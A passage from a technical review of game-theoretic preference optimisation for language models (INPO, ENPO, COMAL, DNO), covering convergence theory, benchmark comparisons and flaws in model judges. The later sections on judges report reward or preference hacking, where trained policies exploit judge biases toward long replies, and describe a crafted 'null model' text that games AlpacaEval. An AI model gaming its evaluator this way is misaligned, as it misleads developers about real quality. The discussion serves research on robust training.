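An exact update can raise the probability of a reply that the policy gives once in a billion tries, but a sampled update can respond only to replies in the sample. Nan and colleagues prove that this limitation can stop INPO completely.

In their example, y₁ always beats y₂, y₂ always beats y₃, and y₁ ties with y₃. The reference model gives y₁ and y₃ a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each, and y₂ the rest of the time. At τ = 0.01, that is about one in 72 billion. INPO draws both replies in a pair from the current policy, so at first it only compares y₂ with itself. The loss is then the same for every policy, and training has no reason to leave the reference model. With n pairs per round, this continues for all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

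4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)).

At τ = 0.01, there is a 95% chance that the policy learns nothing from the first 900 million pairs. Meanwhile, an opponent that always answers y₁ wins almost every comparison and scores 0.75 in the regularised game after its penalty is subtracted. Exact updates with η = 1 would make y₁ as likely as y₂ after about 70 rounds.

The required sample size grows exponentially in 1/τ because a weaker penalty makes rarer replies worth finding. The penalty for always giving a reply with reference probability ε is τ log(1/ε), which is 1/4 in this example, while y₁ gains 1/2 in win rate over the reference model. If τ is halved, a reply with reference probability ε² has the same penalty that a reply with probability ε had before.

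This rules out an efficient guarantee for INPO that holds in every game, but INPO could still succeed on ordinary prompts. The example treats replies as unrelated, whereas the probabilities of a language model's replies depend on shared parameters. If the judge prefers clear answers among the sampled replies, training may also raise the probability of clear answers that the model never sampled. How much this helps is an empirical question, and training can also raise the probability of bad replies that no judge has seen.

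Nan and colleagues' own method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), deliberately looks for informative replies. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw pairs with one reply from an earlier version and the other from a separate *explorer* policy. Estimate the win rate of every reply collected so far against fresh samples from the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the differences in these win rates. An extra term raises the probability of the current policy's own samples, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.
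3. Choose a new explorer that favours replies on which the new policy and some alternative disagree strongly, even though they largely agree on the pairs collected so far.

Under realisability and a limit on log-probability ratios, ENPO has a proven regret bound that grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, without the exponential dependence on 1/τ. It doesn't need a separate preference model or a solver for the whole game. But choosing the explorer means searching over all available policies, and round t takes on the order of t³ comparisons. The bound is also far from useful, since at τ = 0.1, even with the smallest allowed values of its other constants, it guarantees an exploitability below one half only after more than a trillion rounds.

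The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search with a simple approximation. At η = 1,067, where INPO's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 30.2%, DENPO reached 58.3%, the best result in the comparison. At η = 133, the usual step size, DENPO scored 52.0% and INPO 53.7%, so exploration brought no visible benefit there. DENPO's advantage at larger steps may come mainly from the term that keeps each policy close to the last one, but the comparison doesn't separate that term's effect from the effect of exploration.

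## What have experiments on language models shown?

Self-play training usually produces a language model that wins more comparisons than the one it started from. It is much less clear how much of this improvement comes from seeking an equilibrium. Self-play methods also train on fresh replies, often use a new judge, and need a lot of tuning, any of which can raise a win rate.

Five experiments supply most of the evidence:

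| Experiment | Model trained | Judge in training | Length of training | Judge in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | T5X-L | Preference model with 3 billion parameters | 10,000 gradient steps | PaLM 2 Large |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B | Reward model or preference model | 3 rounds | GPT-4 Turbo |
| COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B | Preference model with 8 billion parameters | Up to 42 rounds | Same as in training |
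| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2-2B | New replies at every gradient step | Gemma-3-27B |
| DNO re-implementation | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 3 rounds | GPT-4o |

All five used a model rather than a person as the judge. The trained models are small and, as of late 2026, several generations old, so their absolute scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons within each experiment are still informative.

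### Comparisons with reward-based training

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the same 92,820 human comparisons to train a reward model and a preference model of equal size, whose accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked at about 76% and 78%. The reward model then served for ordinary RLHF, and the preference model for the game. In the game, the opponent was a blend of the current policy and the reference model. A weight of 0 on the reference model gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 makes the reference model the permanent opponent. The resulting policies had these win rates against the RLHF policy:

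| Weight on the reference model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 1/8 | 59.8% |
| 1/4 | 51.9% |
| 3/8 | 56.1% |
| 1/2 | 50.1% |
| 5/8 | 43.6% |
| 3/4 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

Pure self-play roughly tied with RLHF. The best blend, with a weight of 1/8, beat RLHF 59.8% of the time and pure self-play 59.2%. Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons, which limits the sampling error to about 2.3 points. But raising the weight from 1/8 to 1/4 lowered the win rate by eight points, and raising it again to 3/8 recovered four. The theory doesn't predict this dip. Training runs probably differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the opponent, in which case the best of many runs will look better than it is. Weights above 1/2 performed too poorly for this variation to explain.

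Munos and colleagues say that the experiment can't show which approach is better. The two approaches used different judges for training, and the researchers didn't try to find the best settings for each.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox more fairly by training every method from the same starting model with the same judge. They compared it with methods including online DPO, which samples new replies throughout training but uses a loss that assumes the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence.

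Online IPO carries out self-play in the regularised game, yet it won only 47.2% of comparisons against online DPO, which fits poorly with the game-theoretic view. Nash Prox mainly adds to online IPO a second reference model that steadies the updates. The experiment is therefore better evidence that steadier updates help than that playing the game does. Giving online DPO a second reference model too would help to separate these explanations.

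Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations were too slow, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Most of Nash-MD's running time goes to sampling from the blend, and the EGPO code repeatedly moves the optimiser's data in and out of memory.

### Does INPO lead because preferences cycle?

Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new replies, and with SPPO. All three methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. For INPO, the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and trained on the best and worst. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions on which the opponent is an early version of GPT-4. These are the figures from the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference, with length-adjusted win rates for AlpacaEval:

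| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO scored best on both tests. Zhang and colleagues also report that policies trained with the preference model were generally better than those trained with the reward model, which they take as a sign that general preferences matter.

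A reward model ranks all replies to a prompt in a single order, so its preferences can't form a cycle. If INPO did better than iterative DPO because it can handle cycles, its lead should vanish when a reward model is the judge. But INPO still led by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. With the preference model, it led by 14.1 and 8.2 points, so its lead on Arena-Hard was larger with the reward model. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from something else, such as the loss or the way INPO limits each update.

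Besides allowing cyclic preferences, switching from the reward model to the preference model may make judgments more accurate, which should help any method. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the preference model was the more accurate of the two.

Setting τ to zero removes the KL penalty from INPO. In experiments with the preference model, this lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.0 point and the Arena-Hard score by 1.3 points. With the reward model, the scores fell by 2.2 and 1.1 points. Differences of this size are close to the sampling error of a single score. In theory, the penalty lets the latest version of the model converge instead of cycling, but three rounds of training may be too few for cycling to lower the scores noticeably.

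The AlpacaEval scores warrant some caution because INPO's 42.6% is above the 40.5% that Zhang and colleagues list for Claude 3 Opus, a far stronger model that reached 60.4% on Arena-Hard. The methods also differ less on six academic benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, where the starting model averaged 55.5%, iterative DPO 58.8%, SPPO 59.5% and INPO 60.0%. Almost all of INPO's 1.2-point lead over iterative DPO comes from instruction-following and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Iterative DPO was slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics.

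Two other methods that aim to solve the original game have also had encouraging results. In their later work on ONPO, Zhang and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores higher than the strongest baseline's by 21.2% with a Mistral model and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. These are relative gains, so a 9.9% increase on a score of 40 would be about 4 points. Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements from the practical version of Magnetic Preference Optimization, which their convergence theorem doesn't cover.

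### What happens in longer runs?

Three rounds are too few to show whether a policy eventually cycles. Liu and colleagues came closer by running COMAL and INPO for up to 42 rounds. They split about 60,000 prompts into six parts and used one part per round, so the longest runs went through the whole set seven times. Unlike the other groups, they deliberately evaluated the models with the same judge used in training. This keeps the payoffs the same, so it suits a test of whether a method solves the game it was trained on.

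Iterative IPO, which approximates multiplicative weights without a penalty, improved fastest at first, but after the first pass it fell behind the other methods and its replies rapidly grew longer. INPO did better, but its win rate began to fall after five passes with both step sizes tested, η = 500 and η = 100. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass.

The same judge supplied the scores in this test, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes should have scored higher. INPO's decline therefore needs another explanation, which could be circling or overfitting to prompts that the model had already seen several times. Liu and colleagues suspect convergence or overfitting.

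They then compared COMAL with the other methods twice, first using the best version from each run and then the last. COMAL's win rates were:

| Opponent | Best versions | Last versions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO, one round | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO, one round | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, η = 100 | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, η = 500 | 51.3% | 56.8% |

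COMAL won every match, but it beat the best version of INPO on only 51.3% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. That is 413 wins, about ten more than an even split, and chance could easily produce that difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for COMAL's 56.8% win rate when the last versions of the two were compared. COMAL's advantage was therefore that it kept improving for longer, and a developer who saved every version of INPO and picked the best could get nearly the same result.

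Even COMAL's longer improvement may not come from updating the reference model. For the first two passes, COMAL and INPO with η = 500 were the same run. At the start of the third, Liu and colleagues replaced COMAL's reference model with the current policy, but they also cut its step size from 500 to 100. They did not reduce the step size during either INPO run. Smaller steps late in training often help by themselves, so separating the two effects would require another run in which the step size falls but the reference model stays fixed.

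### Rebuilding DNO

Tsai and colleagues ran their re-implementation of practical DNO on two models. They did the experiments in 2024 and published them in November 2026. They had found no earlier independent re-implementation. GPT-4o wrote the teacher replies, rated the candidates and judged the final evaluation, in which it was also one of the opponents. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, with the average length of a reply in characters:

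| | Llama 3.1 8B: win rate | Length | Mistral 7B: win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 1,464 |

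The method improved both models with each round. Without the length adjustment, the final Llama model had 388 wins, 416 losses and one tie against GPT-4o. It also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times its size, although the two were not compared directly.

At the same time, Llama's replies became 69% longer over three rounds, and Mistral's became more than five times as long. About 5% of Llama's final replies reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The rating step did not explicitly discourage long replies.

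GPT-4o's many roles make it hard to tell better replies from replies that GPT-4o merely rates highly. As a partial check, Tsai and colleagues replaced it as rater with a larger open model from the same family as the trained model. Llama kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o, and Mistral kept 82%, so the ratings don't have to come from a proprietary model. But Mistral made all its progress in the first round, and the team didn't record which model wrote the teacher replies in these runs.

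Next they removed parts of the method, using Llama and a separate set of runs. Here are the results after three rounds:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher replies | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's reply always counts as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's reply won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
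| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The version without teacher replies is closest to self-play, because the policy competes only with its own samples. It gained 5.3 points over the starting model, compared with 12.2 for the full method. It also scored almost the same as DPO on a fixed dataset, which used no fresh samples. Tsai and colleagues warn that these two runs had different data and training budgets. Still, most of DNO's gain seems to have depended on a stronger model's replies, which aren't part of the original game.

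Removing the teacher lowered the unadjusted win rate by only 0.9 points, which complicates this conclusion. The full method's advantage comes mainly from the length adjustment, even though its replies are the longest in the table. The adjustment is a statistical estimate, and Tsai and colleagues haven't checked whether it works for replies this long. The evidence for reusing old pairs is a little stronger. The version without them started from a different model, but compared with a run that started from that same model, it scored 9.9 points lower with the adjustment and 3.5 points lower without it.

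Sampling five replies per prompt instead of one made no visible difference. One reply gave 6,733 training pairs and a length-adjusted score of 44.9%, while five gave 68,524 pairs and 43.9%. More samples should make the estimated win rates more accurate and bring each update closer to the exact one, but any such improvement did not raise the benchmark score.

### How much can tuning change a result?

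Tuning can easily matter as much as the choice of method. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates, and switching between them changed the win rate against an older version of GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. They also tested several rating margins using separate training scripts, with a limit of 2,000 steps per round. The run with the usual margin scored 37.7% in these tests, while the full method scored 43.9% with the same margin. This 6.2-point gap is about as large as the apparent effect of removing the teacher. Each configuration ran only once, so it is unknown how much of either difference was due to chance.

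Tsai and colleagues' other baselines, SPPO and online DPO, did even worse, finishing at 31.3% and 29.9%, both below the starting model's 31.7%. They tuned these methods only by choosing between two learning rates, so they draw no conclusions about them. In the INPO experiments, SPPO had doubled its starting model's score.

Liu and colleagues published part of their search for good settings. As they varied the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.02, DPO's win rate against the starting model ranged from 53.3% to 69.4%, and IPO's from 58.0% to 69.1%. The two methods were nearly level when each used its best setting, but a comparison only at a weight of 0.002 would have shown IPO more than seven points ahead.

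A lead of a few points over a baseline is weak evidence that a method is better unless the researchers tuned both methods similarly and repeated the training runs. When these papers report confidence intervals, the intervals account for variation from the choice of prompts and replies, but not for variation between training runs.

### Why a high win rate doesn't mean low exploitability

A benchmark like AlpacaEval measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, whereas exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. In a cyclic game, the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the benchmark opponent in the three-reply game always answers b. A policy that always answers c would score 90%, and the equilibrium policy would score 50%. But the policy that always answers c loses 80% of the time to one that always answers a, while no policy beats the equilibrium policy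 more than half the time.

Ranking models by their win rates against a fixed opponent can be misleading even when there is no cycle. In the summarisation experiment, RLHF beat the starting model more often than the best blend did (99.0% to 98.2%), but lost to the blend head to head. INPO with η = 100 likewise beat the starting model more often than COMAL did (77.0% to 74.5%), but lost to COMAL head to head. In the DNO experiment, the ranking depended on which GPT-4 model was the opponent. DPO on a fixed dataset did worse than all three rounds of DNO against GPT-4o, but better than the first two against the older GPT-4.

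A table of direct matches gives a lower bound on exploitability. For each policy, take the highest win rate that any tested opponent reached against it and subtract one half. Munos and colleagues played 14 models against one another, which gives these bounds under the evaluation judge:

| Policy | Strongest tested opponent | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the reference model | RLHF | 0.352 |
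| RLHF | Blend with weight 1/8 | 0.098 |
| Pure self-play | Blend with weight 1/8 | 0.092 |
| Blend with weight 1/8 | None won more than half | 0 |

The bound of zero for the best blend shows only that none of the other 13 models could exploit it. COMAL's best version passes the same test against six rivals. None of these opponents was trained specifically to beat the policy it faced. A stricter test would be to freeze the final policy, train new opponents against it with the same judge, and report the highest win rate they reach.

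Even that test could miss the best opponent. In the summarisation table, a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 94.3% of its comparisons with that model, while the RLHF policy, which wasn't trained specifically to beat it, won 99.0%.

Few studies measure exploitability directly. Those that do tend to use games small enough to compute the best response, as Tiapkin and colleagues did in their simulations. Wang and colleagues plotted the duality gap for Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, and found that the latest versions produced by standard reinforcement learning methods converged poorly. These results support the theory's explanation of circling, but a language model's replies may not contain the cycles that cause it.

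The win rates of the 14 summarisation models show little sign of cycles. They fit a single ranking, except among four models whose matches with one another all ended within 1.2 points of an even split, well inside the sampling error. But each win rate is an average over many prompts, which could hide cycles among the replies to individual prompts. Tsai and colleagues say they didn't test how DNO handles cyclic preferences, even though such preferences are the main motivation for methods of this kind. Researchers could look for cycles prompt by prompt and check whether self-play gains more on the prompts that have them.

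## What happens when the judge is wrong?

Self-play looks for the equilibrium of the judge's game, so a mistake by the judge becomes a payoff. Let P stand for the preferences the developer cares about, such as those of future users, and P̂ for the judge's version of them. Suppose P̂ is never off by more than δ on any pair of replies. No reply y scores above one half against an exact equilibrium π̂ of the judge's game, so

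P(y ≻ π̂) ≤ P̂(y ≻ π̂) + δ ≤ 1/2 + δ.

The policy's exploitability in the true game is therefore at most δ. If training stops early, with exploitability e in the judge's game, the bound becomes e + δ. The bound of δ can't be improved in general. If the judge rates answers a and b as tied when b really wins with probability 1/2 + δ, then always answering a is an equilibrium of the judge's game, and its true exploitability is exactly δ.

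### One wrong entry

In the three-reply game, a beats c with probability 0.8. Here is what happens if the judge gets only that entry wrong:

| Judge's value for P(a ≻ c) | Equilibrium of the judge's game (a, b, c) | Exploitability in the true game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | (0.364, 0.273, 0.364) | 0 |
| 0.70 | (0.400, 0.200, 0.400) | 0.040 |
| 0.51 | (0.494, 0.012, 0.494) | 0.143 |
| 0.49 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.300 |

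Reply b loses probability first, even though the judge is right about every comparison involving b. Between 0.51 and 0.49, the majority verdict flips, c becomes the overall winner, and the policy's true exploitability more than doubles.

When margins are narrow, however, a small error by the judge can change the equilibrium policy a lot while barely lowering its win rate. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, worry about what they call fragile consensus, where the equilibrium depends on a margin too narrow to distinguish from noise. Suppose that y₁ beats y₂ 53% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 80% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 80% of the time. The equilibrium is about (0.476, 0.476, 0.048). If y₂ in fact beats y₁ 53% of the time, the correct policy always answers y₂, but y₂ wins only 52.9% of the time against the mixture.

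### Why a small average error isn't enough

The most harmful errors are large ones on unusual replies, and a uniform bound δ has to cover those too. Developers can check a judge only on replies they have collected, but training then moves the policy toward other replies. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that optimisation favours whatever the judge overrates, so it amplifies errors instead of averaging over them.

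Suppose the starting model gives a reply g once in a million tries. The judge gives g a 90% chance of beating any other reply, but the true chance is 1%. The judge's average error on pairs drawn from the starting model is only about two in a million. Yet the equilibrium of the game defined by the judge's preferences is to answer g every time, which has a true exploitability of 0.49.

A more realistic bound therefore has to include how far the policies move. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference model μ, and define the *coverage* of a policy as C(π) = Σ π(y)²/μ(y). Coverage is 1 for the reference model itself, and 4 for a policy that concentrates evenly on a quarter of the reference model's probability. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives, for any opponent π,

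P(π ≻ π̂) ≤ 1/2 + ε √(C(π) C(π̂)).

With ε = 0.05 and a coverage of 4 for both policies, the opponent wins at most 70% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues prove a related result for a method that samples replies from the starting model and computes the equilibrium among them. With enough samples, the method's duality gap is at most 3ε times the largest coverage any policy can have, and they construct games in which no algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor. The largest coverage is one divided by the smallest reference probability. For reply g the bound is about 3,800, but a duality gap can't exceed 1, so for a language model the theorem mostly confirms that average accuracy guarantees nothing about rare replies.

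### Faults of model judges

Swapping the order of two replies can change a model's verdict on which is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo compare three chat models' replies to AlpacaEval prompts, showing each pair in both orders. For more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three pairwise preferences depended on the order. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that order matters most when the replies are close in quality, and that even the best judges fail on roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

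Judging each pair in both orders removes much of this bias, but not the judge's bias toward long replies or its own style, which Tsai and colleagues list among the known faults. They also cite a 2026 study of *preference leakage*, a judge's bias toward models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model wrote the data and judged the results, and 3–9% when two models from the same family did. GPT-4o filled both roles in their main DNO runs, in which the trained models' replies grew much longer. A policy can exploit such biases gradually, because slightly longer replies win slightly more often.

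Reply g also has a real counterpart. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2025 attack in which a "null model" returned the same crafted text to every prompt and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-play would be unlikely to produce that text, because training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes.

### How often do judges' verdicts cycle?

Several recent studies have counted cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Ahmed and colleagues checked PairRM, the small judge used to train SPPO.

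| Judge | Replies compared | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Chat replies | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chat replies | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Four models, including GPT-4o-mini | Summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| PairRM | Summaries | 1.4% |

A judge that picked winners by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to chance. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three chat models were about equally good.

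The frequency of cycles varies a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33% to 67% of Gupta and Kumar's documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, when the maximum for eight summaries is 20. Cycles nearly vanish when verdicts are averaged over prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among the overall win rates of 20 models.

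### Should a policy mix replies because of a judge's cycles?

If the judge reverses each verdict at random with probability q, every margin shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2q, and the equilibrium doesn't change. In the three-reply game, it remains (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) even when q = 0.4. Only errors that differ from pair to pair can create a cycle in the preference function or move the equilibrium.

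Judges do make such errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* asked seven open models which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. These questions have a correct ranking, yet the models' choices were less consistent than a single ranking with random noise would produce, even when the prompt and order were fixed. For Qwen 3.6 35B, this excess inconsistency was almost zero on cities but large on moral dilemmas. Other studies also link cycles to poor judging. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work in which weaker judges produced more cycles, and in *Who can we trust?* (2026), a judge's freedom from cycles correlated at 0.90 with its estimated reliability.

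But cycles don't always come from poor judging. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), step-by-step reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate but also more prone to cycles. Xu and colleagues also saw more cycles with this reasoning, although it reduced the effect of the order of the responses. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where the order didn't change any verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge weighs different qualities in different comparisons.

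Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles they found are sparse noise, because removing them didn't bring the judges' rankings closer to people's. But the test ranked only eight systems, which is too few to show much. Where the exact repair changed the agreement with people, the change was equivalent to reordering a single pair.

A false cycle in the judge's preferences makes the policy mix replies when one of them is best, but the loss is small if the replies are nearly tied. Suppose that a really beats b 52% of the time, b beats c 52%, and a beats c 54%, but the judge gets the last pair wrong and picks c over a 52% of the time. The judge's equilibrium is an even mixture, and a beats it only 52% of the time. Most judge cycles probably involve near-ties like these. The loss is larger if the three replies answer a factual question, c is correct, and the judge's preferences still form the usual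 three-reply game. A reliable judge would prefer c to each of the others 90% of the time. With this judge, the policy gives the correct answer only 36% of the time, and always answering c would beat it 75% of the time.

The case for mixing was that people disagree, but that reason doesn't apply when a judge is confused about a fact. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) instead filters out judgments that create cycles, but its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists, and it acknowledges that the filter may remove real cycles. A reasonable compromise would be to discard cycles on questions with a checkable answer and keep others only if they persist when the response order is swapped, the judge is called repeatedly, and a second judge is used.

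### Do preference models resist reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Munos and colleagues wrote that one advantage of optimising preferences directly is that it may avoid reward hacking. The game offers some protection, because an overrated reply has to beat every rival, including the best one.

Suppose a judge wrongly prefers a trick reply g to an ordinary reply y 90% of the time, but correctly prefers a good reply r to both y (70%) and g (60%). The equilibrium is to always answer r. If 80% of the training data are y and the rest is split evenly between g and r, a reward model gives g a Borda score (its average win rate against the data) of 0.81 and r only 0.67, so a policy that maximises reward always answers g. If the judge also prefers g to r, the equilibrium is to answer g too. In self-play, g then wins only half the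 time once both players use it, but neither can gain by switching to another reply.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, tested this with Nash-EMA, whose opponent is a moving average of past parameters. They compared it with reward-based training and their own methods, tuning each for its best evaluation score and using a prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash as the outside evaluator. On summarisation, Nash-EMA levelled off below their own methods, as ordinary reward-based training did. On helpfulness, it roughly matched their methods' win rates but gave much longer and more idiosyncratic replies, so a preference model alone evidently wasn't enough to prevent preference hacking.

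Gupta and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*, which means training against the least favourable preference function that still fits the data. If the opponent can give any reply, this can make the policy choose replies the data don't cover. Suppose the data show that y₁ always beats y₂ and contain no comparisons with y₃. An opponent might answer y₃, and in the worst case y₃ beats everything, so the pessimistic policy gives y₃ half the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to replies that the data cover, and the policy goes back to y₁. Pessimism with a reward model avoids this problem because an unfamiliar reply gets a low score.

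One practical method was built on a preference model and another on a reward model. Both kept improving without the later decline that hacking causes. This suggests that pessimism protected them and that the choice between preferences and rewards mattered little.

### Playing against a range of judges

Ahmed and colleagues apply a similar idea to the whole game. An adversary chooses both the opponent and the judge, which may be any preference function whose KL divergence from the learned one, summed over all pairs, is at most ρ. The policy maximises its worst-case penalised win rate. A budget of ρ = 0.2 would be enough to move one even comparison to about 80–20.

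Finding the worst judge exactly is computationally hard in general, so one paper solves an approximate game with four players: the policy, the opponent, the judge, and a multiplier that penalizes the judge for moving away from the learned preferences. Optimistic mirror descent brings the average policy within order 1/√T of the best robust policy, plus an approximation error. Unless a stronger assumption holds, the bound on that error is at least ρ/(4τ). In the paper's small games, where τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, this is 1, the entire range of a win rate. The paper acknowledges that none of its experiments verifies the guarantees.

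The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In 60 three-reply games with one narrow margin, robust training at ρ = 0.2 raised the worst-case score by an average of 0.031, or 96% of the possible gain. But policies trained at ρ = 0.4 did worse than the standard equilibrium when the judge was nearly right, so the developer has to guess how wrong the judge might be.

A second test used continuations of film reviews and three simulated groups of annotators. In one setting, the robust policy scored at least one half against the standard policy under 98.6% of slightly altered judges. This is suspiciously high, because an exact equilibrium can't lose under the original judge and so should lose under only about half of the slightly altered ones. The count includes ties, and the standard policy solves a game with a KL penalty. Either fact could explain the figure without any gain in robustness.

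The best evidence comes from summarisation. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PairRM and evaluated it with three larger models not used in training. The robust version beat Nash-MD in five of six comparisons, with win rates from 57.7% to 73.2%, and roughly tied in the sixth. However, it also replaced Nash-MD's blended opponent with a separately trained one, so some of the gain may be unrelated to uncertainty about the judge.

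### Softening verdicts on similar replies

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, address a narrower fault. They found that PairRM often gives extreme verdicts on replies that mean almost the same thing, and SPPO then trains the policy to match those numbers. Their method measures the similarity S of two replies with a separate embedding model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrinks the judge's margin:

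P_c(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + (1 − S) (P̂(y ≻ y′) − 1/2).

Similarity doesn't depend on the order of the replies, so the two probabilities still add up to one and the game stays symmetric. The average-policy guarantee therefore still holds, but for the equilibrium of the altered game. If a and c had a similarity of 0.5 in the three-reply game, the margin between them would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the equilibrium would move to about (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). A second term in the loss pushes the network's internal representations of the two replies apart to stop them from collapsing together.

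Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B trained with S-SPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and avoided the decline they saw with SPPO. S-SPPO probably helps by making training steadier. If two replies are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which one the policy favours, but large random targets add noise to every update.

The correction can also hide real differences. An embedding model may produce very similar embeddings for "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol". The correction also barely reduces the inflated margin of a strange reply that the judge overrates, because that reply resembles no others.

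### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's log-odds that y beats y′ into an ordinary reward difference, r(y) − r(y′), plus a cyclic term that averages to zero for every reply.

In the three-reply game, the log-odds are 2.20 for b over a, 2.20 for c over b, and 1.39 for a over c. Averaging each reply's log-odds against all three replies gives rewards of −0.27 for a, 0 for b, and 0.27 for c. Subtracting the reward differences from the log-odds leaves a cycle in which b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c, each by 1.93. The rewards alone would make the policy always answer c, while the cycle alone would make it mix the three replies evenly.

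The training method DSPPO changes the judge over time. It starts with the ranking and adds the cyclic part later, so that the policy learns general quality before finer distinctions. Because the payoffs change between rounds, a no-regret bound applies to the average of the games from all rounds, and in a short run the early games still have a large weight in that average.

With a judge built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DSPPO reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, well ahead of SPPO with either a Bradley-Terry judge or a purely cyclic-style one. That comparison changes both the judge and the schedule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The new judge was also more accurate on a standard test of reward models, by 1.23 points in the example Huang and colleagues highlight.

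Splitting the judge's preferences into a ranking and a cyclic part doesn't reveal which part is wrong, since a bias toward longer answers would appear in the ranking. But it lets a developer give the cyclic part less weight, without discarding the rest, if they suspect the cycles are noise.

### Looking for the errors

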